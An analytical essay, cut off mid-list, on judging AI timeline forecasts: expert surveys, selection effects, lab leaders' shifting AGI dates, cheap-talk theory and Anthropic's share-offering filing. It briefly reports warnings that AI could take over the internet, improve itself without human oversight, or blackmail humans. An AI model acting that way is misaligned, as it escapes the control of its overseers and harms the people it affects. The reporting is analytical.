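AI Impacts looked for evidence of selection in public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher in other subfields. Futurists expected it slightly earlier still, and everyone else expected it later than the AI researchers did. The samples were tiny, as the predictions made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. AI Impacts thought selection could probably account for two decades at most, since some of the gap might be explained by knowledge,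 wishful thinking or the common habit of underestimating how long projects take.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had studied the same body of predictions in 2012 and found little difference between experts and non-experts. The two findings are compatible because they compare different groups. AGI researchers and other AI researchers both count as experts, while futurists and the remaining people mostly count as non-experts. Comparing these two broad groups can miss a large gap inside each. Suppose AGI researchers said 20 years on average, other AI researchers 40, futurists 15 and the rest 50 (these averages are invented). With the group sizes above, the experts would average 31 years and the non-experts about 32.

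Both analyses are now mainly of historical interest because they cover predictions from before modern language models, when few researchers took AGI seriously and those who worked on it were unusual. Today the largest AI companies openly aim to build AGI. If selection still matters, it probably matters more in who joins a frontier lab than in who picks a particular subfield.

### A panel of 339 experts

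The best current comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds of questions. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute put the same questions to 1,400 members of the public and to 60 superforecasters, whose forecasts on short-range questions have proved unusually accurate.

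LEAP's questions are mostly about things that can eventually be measured, such as the share of working hours in which Americans use AI. The institute pays panel members partly for accuracy, under rules that maximize their expected pay if they state what they really believe. Most older surveys paid respondents a flat fee or nothing.

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The forecasts did not support economists' reputation for doubting AI or industry staff's reputation for overselling it.

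The experts still disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them expected most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from AI-discovered drugs, while another quarter expected less than 10%. To measure the disagreement, Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in the forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts. Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with 10% of working hours and another thinks 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their own uncertainty contributes a variance of 10², or 100. Each forecast is also 10 points from the average of 20, so their disagreement contributes another 100, half of the total.

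LEAP's real figures were close to this, with 49% of the variation coming from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Since the four groups had similar averages, most of the disagreement must be within groups, such as between one economist and another, and an expert's employer or specialism is only a weak guide to their forecast.

Some of the disagreement is about how far to trust interested parties. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematical problems. The median expert put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Panel members who thought this likely often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one. Those who thought it unlikely mostly ignored the remark or dismissed such statements, and one of them complained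 of "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Hassabis had an interest in saying it, but he was also better placed to know than the people who dismissed him.

Although no group differences appeared, comparing "industry" with "economists" could easily miss a gap between frontier-lab staff and everybody else. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The rest included people at smaller companies, who may have a much smaller stake in AGI.

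Staff of the top AI labs also made up 18% of the people the institute first tried to recruit but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, and this barely changed the results. But weighting only adjusts the answers they received, so if the lab staff with the most to hide or the most dramatic forecasts were the ones who declined, the results would still lack their views.

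LEAP asked its members about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

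The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The typical expert therefore seems to think AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier year, 2047. In 2025 they had expected a little less progress than the experts on most questions. Since then, both groups have raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology like electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most superforecasters don't have careers in AI to protect, so their move towards the experts is some evidence that the experts' forecasts come from more than self-interest, though it is weaker evidence if the superforecasters were deferring to the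 experts.

### What lab staff and academics say about each other

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a difference between researchers at frontier labs and those at universities. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

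The interviews were about whether AI will automate AI research. If it does, AI systems could build better AI systems, which could build even better ones. Many people who expect AGI soon expect it to happen this way. Most of the frontier-lab staff saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. The former lab staff had mixed views.

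Employers did not determine everyone's opinion. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student disagreed, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will transform a field, so it is hard to train a system to come up with them. One lab researcher criticised the idea that self-improving AI would suddenly start working, and expected the change to be gradual.

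Participants from the labs said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. One of them said that people in universities feel they can't talk about it without risking their funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

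More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Lab staff mentioned selection, since committed believers often leave universities to join labs. A former lab researcher said the labs were confident because people there had watched AI improve for years, despite repeated arguments that it would stall. An outsider could have seen much of this progress in released models, but probably later and less vividly.

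These accounts suggest that listeners should discount academic scepticism as much as enthusiasm in a lab. If a young academic would lose standing by predicting that AGI will arrive soon, listeners learn little from their silence. They learn more from a professor who predicts it anyway, or from a lab employee who tells colleagues that progress is about to stall.

Experts' views may depend on where they work as well as who employs them, so financial interests may not fully explain differences between an American lab and a European university. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money, and that people there mostly think an explosion of machine intelligence is impossible or years away. Several participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the UK.

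The study is too small to measure any of these effects. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations and professional contacts, many of them from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study. Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the interviews into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". Their published sample prompt includes each participant's type of employer along with the transcript. If they did the same for every category, Claude may have read an ambiguous answer as more optimistic when it came from a lab. They could easily have ruled this out by hiding the employer.

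LEAP and these interviews can both be right. LEAP grouped a few frontier-lab staff with many other people from industry, and asked mainly about outcomes such as electricity use and drug sales, which depend on regulation and customers as well as on AI. Field and colleagues asked about a technical path that lab staff work on every day. Lab staff may be more confident about that path but still expect fairly ordinary effects on the economy by 2030.

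Employers seem to matter more when the question is about the employers themselves. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, AI experts at universities were less confident than those at private companies that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Company experts may be loyal to their employers, or people who distrust companies may avoid working for them. Pew also found that 56% of experts as a whole expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults, as Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, reports. The direction of this gap fits AI Impacts' selection argument, but it also fits the simpler idea that experts know more about what AI can do.

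### Wording can matter more than employer

AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. In September 2026 it published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the results of its December 2024 round. For that round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

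AI Impacts asks researchers about two milestones that sound almost the same. The first is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2042 and the occupation milestone by 2098.

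The gap between the two dates has narrowed from 69 years in the 2023 round to 56. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why it is still so large. People may think of an occupation as including trust, responsibility and a licence to practise, which don't come to mind when they think about tasks. Or they may find the loss of every job harder to imagine.

This gap is far larger than any difference LEAP found between professions, and nearly three times the gap AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and their colleagues. If a newspaper asked computer scientists about tasks and economists about occupations, it could report that the two professions disagree by half a century, even if they would have given the same answers to the same question.

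AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. It combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. This range describes what researchers believed at the time of the survey more fairly than a headline date of 2042.

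Changes between rounds are easier to interpret, because AI Impacts keeps the wording the same. The 50% date for tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Wording cannot explain this drop, though a change in respondents might explain some of it, since the people who publish at AI conferences have changed as the field has grown.

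The sample probably has too few researchers from frontier labs, because AI Impacts finds people through their publications and the labs now publish less. A response rate of 10% could also distort the results. If 40% of AI researchers expected AGI soon and were twice as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up 57% of respondents. In the 2023 round most groups responded at similar rates, but AI Impacts can only compare groups by characteristics it knows for everyone it invited, and it doesn't know all their opinions about AGI.

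A survey can also get very different answers by asking what worries people instead of how likely something is. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risks. These results are compatible, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which they can already see. But a campaigner could accurately quote only the figure that suited them.

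The people who write the questions have opinions and funders too. Open Philanthropy, a funder closely linked to effective altruism, helped pay for LEAP. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on current problems instead of speculating about future risks, and their 3% figure supports that view. But they also expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, so their report that the two were similar on risk deserves a little more trust.

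LEAP's best-known mistake was in how it described a forecast. The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, the scenario closest to what some lab leaders predict. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. After readers pointed out the difference in November 2025, the institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

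Forecasting how a panel will vote is different from giving the probability of an outcome. Suppose a panel member thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not. They would forecast a vote share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate would give almost the same answer if they thought a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" anyway. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question, so nobody can now tell what the 23% means. The mistake affects only this question, and LEAP's comparisons between professions mostly use other questions.

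Expert forecasts for AGI may depend on how it is defined. In an October 2026 poll, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. About 22% said it already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. LEAP's median expert gave 2050, but for a system that outperforms most professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price. The difference could come from the definitions, the months between the surveys or who chose to answer Cybernews, and 103 respondents are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable.

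### Why groups reveal little about commitment

If a well-worded survey found that lab staff expect AGI much sooner than academics do, it still wouldn't show why. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to join labs, lab staff may know more, or their pay and colleagues may influence their views. These explanations make different predictions about what happens when people change jobs or a lab's models become public.

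| Why lab staff might expect AGI sooner | Forecasts before they joined | Forecasts after they leave | Outsiders' forecasts once the models are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists join labs | Already earlier than average | Still earlier | No particular change |
| Lab staff know more | About average | Still earlier, at least for a while | Move towards the lab staff's |
| Pay or colleagues influence them | About average | Move back towards the average | No particular change |

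There is little evidence for filling in this table. The four former lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views, which fits any of the three rows. People who leave may also be unusual, since some resign because they disagree with their employer and others keep their shares in the company. A better test would follow the same people from one job to the next. LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly and plans to continue for three years, so it might eventually do this if enough panel members change jobs.

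Averages can also hide how committed experts are to their forecasts. Ten open-minded experts who all expect AGI around 2045 would have the same average as a group in which five have staked their careers on 2030 and five on 2060, although nothing is likely to change the minds of anyone in the second group. The second group's forecasts are much more spread out, but so are those of open-minded people who have little evidence and read it differently. The large disagreement between individuals in LEAP therefore doesn't show how many of them are committed to a position.

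Employer categories are also too broad. Until late 2025, a survey would have classed Yann LeCun as an employee of a leading AI company, along with colleagues who were building the language models he criticised. Surveys that sort people by employer do not record their commitment to a particular technical approach, such as LeCun's.

Group comparisons are still useful for testing the assumptions that all industry forecasts are hype or that all economists are ignorant of the technology. Anyone who holds either view has to explain why the two groups gave LEAP such similar answers. But LEAP pays its members for accuracy, and they may have other incentives when they speak elsewhere. The head of a lab, for example, could give LEAP a cautious forecast while promising investors AGI within three years.

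## Separating what project leaders believe from what they say in public

The leaders of AI projects talk to investors, recruits, regulators, rivals and the public, and each audience gives them a reason to stress something different. Elon Musk valued his company xAI at $250 billion when it merged with SpaceX in February 2026. That spring he was in court suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded. The Next Web reports that he described xAI there as a fraction of OpenAI's size. Both statements can be true, but he had a reason to stress xAI's high value in the merger and its small size in court, where it would help him look like a wronged donor rather than a competitor.

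Project leaders may also choose their public positions to attract recruits. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the company need not share its science once it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Outsiders heard about the openness but not about this reason for it. What a person or company says in public can differ in this way from what they believe without anyone lying.

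### How four leaders' statements changed

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has changed his predicted date for AGI more than once. In June 2025 he said AGI would begin to happen in 2030, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical study of AGI forecasts. The later estimates in the table come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) and Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026).

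| Date | Setting | Hassabis's estimate for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Interview with Axios | 5 to 10 years away |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum in Davos | 5 to 10 years away |
| May 2026 | Interview with Axios after a Google product event | Around 2030, possibly 2029 |
| Late May 2026 | Talk at Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year |
| August 2026 | Interview with WSJ Magazine | 2028 or 2029 |

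Gary Marcus, the critic of deep learning, compared the Davos and Stanford statements. The first implies that AGI will arrive between 2031 and 2036 and the second between 2029 and 2031, so the two ranges, given about four months apart, overlap only at 2031. At Davos, Hassabis had also used a very demanding definition of AGI, a system with every cognitive ability humans have, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and said that current systems were nowhere near it.

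Some of the change was presentation. Hassabis closed the Google event in May by saying that we are at "the foothills of the singularity", and told Semafor that his team had debated the line. He told Axios that he used provocative terms partly to get governments, economists and the public to prepare. But new evidence probably influenced him as well. AI had improved a lot since January, and he gave similar dates at Stanford and in a magazine interview.

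Sam Altman of OpenAI first made forecasts about AGI, then questioned the term. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and that AI agents would soon join the workforce. By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". Late that year he told an interviewer he wished everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by" AGI and were moving on to superintelligence. When the interviewer relayed this to Hassabis at Davos, Hassabis answered that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. A few days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Altman called AGI something like "an irrelevant marketing term", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

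At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's formal launch materials made no such claim. Reaching AGI once had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft a reason to challenge any announcement. Brockman said that the term no longer had this contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Very little therefore depended on whether the AGI era had begun when Brockman announced it.

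Dario Amodei of Anthropic has changed his tone more than his forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. In early 2025 he wrote that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. That summer he told Big Technology, for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), that he wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems got closer. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later he called for the whole industry to slow down, and warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet.

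Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic to lead a project, has hardly changed his view. At Davos in January 2025, while still at Meta, he predicted that something better would replace large language models within three to five years. He makes the same case as head of AMI Labs, now partly to investors whose money depends on it. Because his prediction has a deadline, around 2028 to 2030, it is easier to check than Altman's recent remarks.

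### Optimists, liars and promises that come true

The three leaders who expect AGI soon give dates about twenty years earlier than the median expert on the LEAP panel. If the panel is closer to the truth, the leaders may sincerely believe dates that are too early, or they may give earlier dates than they believe. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has spent much of his career trying to tell these two explanations apart. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. Costs exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten projects, by 28% on average, and forecasts had not improved in seventy years.

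Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest errors would include both overestimates and underestimates, and would shrink as planners learned from them. They concluded that planners were deliberately understating costs to get projects approved. But selection could partly produce the same pattern even if nobody lied. If ten honest planners make random errors and a government funds the cheapest proposal, the winner will usually be someone who guessed too low. Investors in AI may introduce a similar bias when they back the founders with the boldest forecasts.

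Sociologists of expectations offer a third explanation, that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, describes how promises about a technology attract money and people, and how those who accept the money must then try to deliver. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, became a target that chip companies planned around. A lab might likewise be fifteen years from AGI on its present budget but five years away if investors believe a five-year forecast and fund the lab accordingly. Its leader's forecast of five years would then be neither a mistake nor a lie, though it would still fail if no amount of money could make the approach work.

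*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) gives an example of promises that could work this way, comparing essays that Altman and Amodei published in autumn 2024. Altman's is about a thousand words long and reads like prophecy, while Amodei's is about ten thousand and full of hedges. But both present AGI as inevitable and companies like theirs as indispensable to making it go well, which leaves readers little reason not to support them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* goes further by linking shifting timelines to funding cycles. The dates it lists fit that idea, but the timelines would also have shifted if leaders were reacting to better models.

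An observer who could see inside a company could tell the three explanations apart. A sincere overoptimist gives colleagues the same date they give the public and plans for it. Someone misstating their view uses a later date in private plans. If the promise is meant to attract the money needed to meet it, the leader will admit in private that the date depends on funding, and the date will slip when funding does. Flyvbjerg recommends showing overoptimists how long similar projects took, but this does nothing about deliberate misstatement, which calls for penalties.

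### Why unverifiable statements carry little information

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that people can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. The following numerical example is a simple case of their model.

Suppose the right amount for an investor to put into a lab is between $0 and $100 billion, with every amount equally likely. Only the lab's leader knows the right amount, and the leader always wants $10 billion more than that. If the investor believed any exact figure the leader gave, the leader would overstate the right amount by $10 billion. The investor would start subtracting $10 billion, the leader would add more, and soon the investor could learn nothing from the figures.

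The investor can believe a vaguer message. Suppose the leader reports "research is going badly" when the right amount is below $30 billion and "research is going well" when it is above. The investor responds with the middle of the reported range, $15 billion or $65 billion. If the right amount is exactly $30 billion, the leader would like $40 billion, which is equally far from both. The leader therefore prefers $15 billion when the right amount is below $30 billion and $65 billion when it is above, and has no reason to send the wrong message.

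The further apart the leader's and the investor's interests are, the less the leader can convey. A leader who wants only $5 billion extra can credibly send three different messages, with cut-offs at about $13 billion and $47 billion. One who wants $25 billion extra or more can't convey anything, and the investor should put in $50 billion whatever the leader says. The investor in the model knows how large the bias is and allows for it, so isn't fooled. Real investors and voters have to guess how large it is.

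The model also has only one listener. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons added a second in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), and showed that a public statement can be more credible than a private one if the audiences would react in opposite ways. For example, a leader who exaggerates a model's power to impress investors may alarm regulators. That risk discourages exaggeration only if alarming regulators is bad for the company, which critics of the labs doubt.

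### Are warnings of danger also advertising?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He meant criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. Such criticism spreads the hype and can bring the critics attention and grants. Marcus makes a similar argument about AI in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026). He says that people who warned of imminent AGI gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival, though he thinks most of them meant well.

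Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI executives of hyping their products to raise valuations and bring in regulation that would protect the companies from competitors. In June 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and urged an industry-wide pause. According to Fortune (2026), its evidence was that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic could also use both figures to advertise the coding assistant it sells.

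*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the idea that talk of extinction drove investment. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and caused the alarm. That seems right for 2023, but it doesn't rule out that later warnings also attracted some investment.

Warnings can also invite regulation, which most companies dislike. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation and called for limits on chip exports to China, which drew a rebuke from the head of Nvidia. Still, an established company may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and an industry-wide pause would benefit whichever company is ahead when it begins. Support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of sincerity unless the rules would clearly hurt the company asking for them.

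People with no shares to sell give similar warnings, among them Yoshua Bengio and many of the academics in AI Impacts' surveys. So people can hold this belief without a financial motive, though this doesn't show that any particular executive holds it. The executives' statements from before they had a product are better evidence. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety problems in 2016, when he worked at Google.

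It also helps to consider whether a warning makes the company look good. "Our model may soon build its own successor" makes the engineers look skilled, while "We do not yet have a plan" makes the company look unprepared. A senior Anthropic researcher made almost exactly that admission in September 2026. Marcus is probably right that warnings bring publicity, but that alone doesn't make them insincere.

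### What belief costs

A costly signal is an act or statement that would be a large sacrifice for someone who did not believe what it conveys. Private documents require no such sacrifice, but their writers usually have no public to persuade, so the documents can be better evidence of belief than most sacrifices.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many such documents public. The Verge (2026) lists a June 2015 email in which Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for a lab that would create general AI. This was seven years before ChatGPT, so OpenAI's founders did not make up that goal to help sell a product. But the email was also a sales pitch, because Musk was a possible donor who worried about AI. Brockman was not writing to a donor in his diary, where he said in 2017 that the commitment to remain a nonprofit would be "a lie" if the company soon changed its structure (The Next Web, *Brockman's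 diary called it a lie. Now a jury will hear it*).

The trial in spring 2026 added sworn testimony. Altman said the co-founders had felt that no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). RTÉ reported Sutskever's testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman's conduct for the company's directors. The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, so the verdict does not settle who was honest. The documents and testimony show that the founders took AGI seriously long before it could make them money, and that Brockman privately doubted a public promise. Most of this evidence concerns control of the company, and it reveals little about when OpenAI's leaders expected AGI.

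Of the people who gave something up, Daniel Kokotajlo risked the most. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares, but he could not have known this when he refused. His refusal is strong evidence that he thought he might have something important to say, but weaker evidence about when he expected AGI, since he could have wanted to speak freely about OpenAI's safety practices whatever he thought about AGI timelines.

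Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still has a financial stake in AI through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, AI leaders are more worried than their public statements suggest, which is the opposite of what the advertising charge implies. Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him by writing that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

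David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Robinson was well informed about how OpenAI handled risk, and his resignation suggests that he was seriously unhappy with it, but the resignation is not a forecast of AGI.

Sincere insiders can be badly wrong. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, OpenAI was still releasing models in the usual way.

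Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He risked embarrassing his employer a few weeks before it filed to go public. The State of AI, a news site, argues that no company would engineer such a message before selling shares. That argument is persuasive for Hubinger's post but not for the warning Anthropic itself published in June. Hubinger's job exists because people worry about this risk, and Anthropic recruits people who share that worry. His statement is good evidence of what he believes, but the 10% figure is only his judgement.

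Bets usually involve smaller stakes, but they can put a number on a belief. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $20,000 to charity if it did, and Brundage $2,000 if it did not. At those odds, Marcus should take the bet only if he thinks AI's chance of success is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Brundage needs only to think it is higher, so the bet reveals much more about Marcus's belief than about Brundage's.

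Betting on extinction is harder because nobody would be left to collect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone. Market prices are therefore no guide to how likely investors think that outcome is.

A company's spending can also show what it expects. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by November 2026, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue in the latest quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Without further growth, revenue would not cover the payments due in the coming year, so Anthropic's managers must expect demand to keep rising fast. But demand could rise a great deal without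 AGI, and much of the money at risk belongs to investors. Sociologists of expectations would also predict heavy spending after years of promises.

### Anthropic's filing

Insincerity carries much more legal risk in a filing to sell shares than on a podcast. Anthropic published such a filing, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. US law lets investors sue a company over important false statements or omissions in an S-1, and the executives who sign it can be liable too. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even an opinion can count as false if the company did not really hold it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission can also ask a company to substantiate its claims before the sale.

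But these penalties mostly discourage companies from sounding too positive. Investors may sue over a risk the company left out, but rarely over a listed risk that never came about. Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" would make sense even if its executives believed none of it. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, an expert on share offerings told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic used 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, but the number of pages doesn't show how likely those risks are.

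Anthropic also worded the warning carefully. It wrote that people had raised such concerns "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. This statement would be true even if every executive disagreed with the concerns. Mowshowitz thinks the company downplayed the danger quite a lot and tried to sound as normal as possible. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had told the public that the industry must slow down. The two documents may reflect the same beliefs, but they give different impressions of how worried Anthropic is.

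Anthropic's statements about its own research are more revealing. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic wrote that it might reach this threshold imminently, based on its internal estimates and what it expected of future models. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, again because of what it expected and not what it had observed in current models. These statements are good evidence that Anthropic's management really expects AI to speed up its research sharply. Many investors would like to hear them, so they do not go against Anthropic's interests, but the company would have trouble defending them in court if its internal estimates contradicted them.

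Whether project leaders are right is a separate question. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provided better evidence after Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This supports the claim that progress has sped up, but outsiders cannot fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

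## Drawing conclusions from what companies keep secret

Frontier labs publish little about how they train their models or what their unreleased ones can do, and outsiders have to guess why. A company that says nothing may be hiding a lead from its rivals or a lack of progress from its investors. It may also have found something dangerous, such as a new way to break into computers, that it doesn't want to spread. Outsiders can easily choose whichever explanation fits what they already believe about how close AGI is.

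### When silence means bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described a situation in which silence is unambiguous. A seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of a product. Unlike the lab leader in Crawford and Sobel's model, the seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because the buyer can check whatever the seller discloses.

Suppose labs are worth between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely, and any lab can prove its value to investors for free.

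1. If every lab stayed silent, investors would value each one at the average, 50.
2. A lab worth more than 50 would gain by proving it, so all of these labs disclose.
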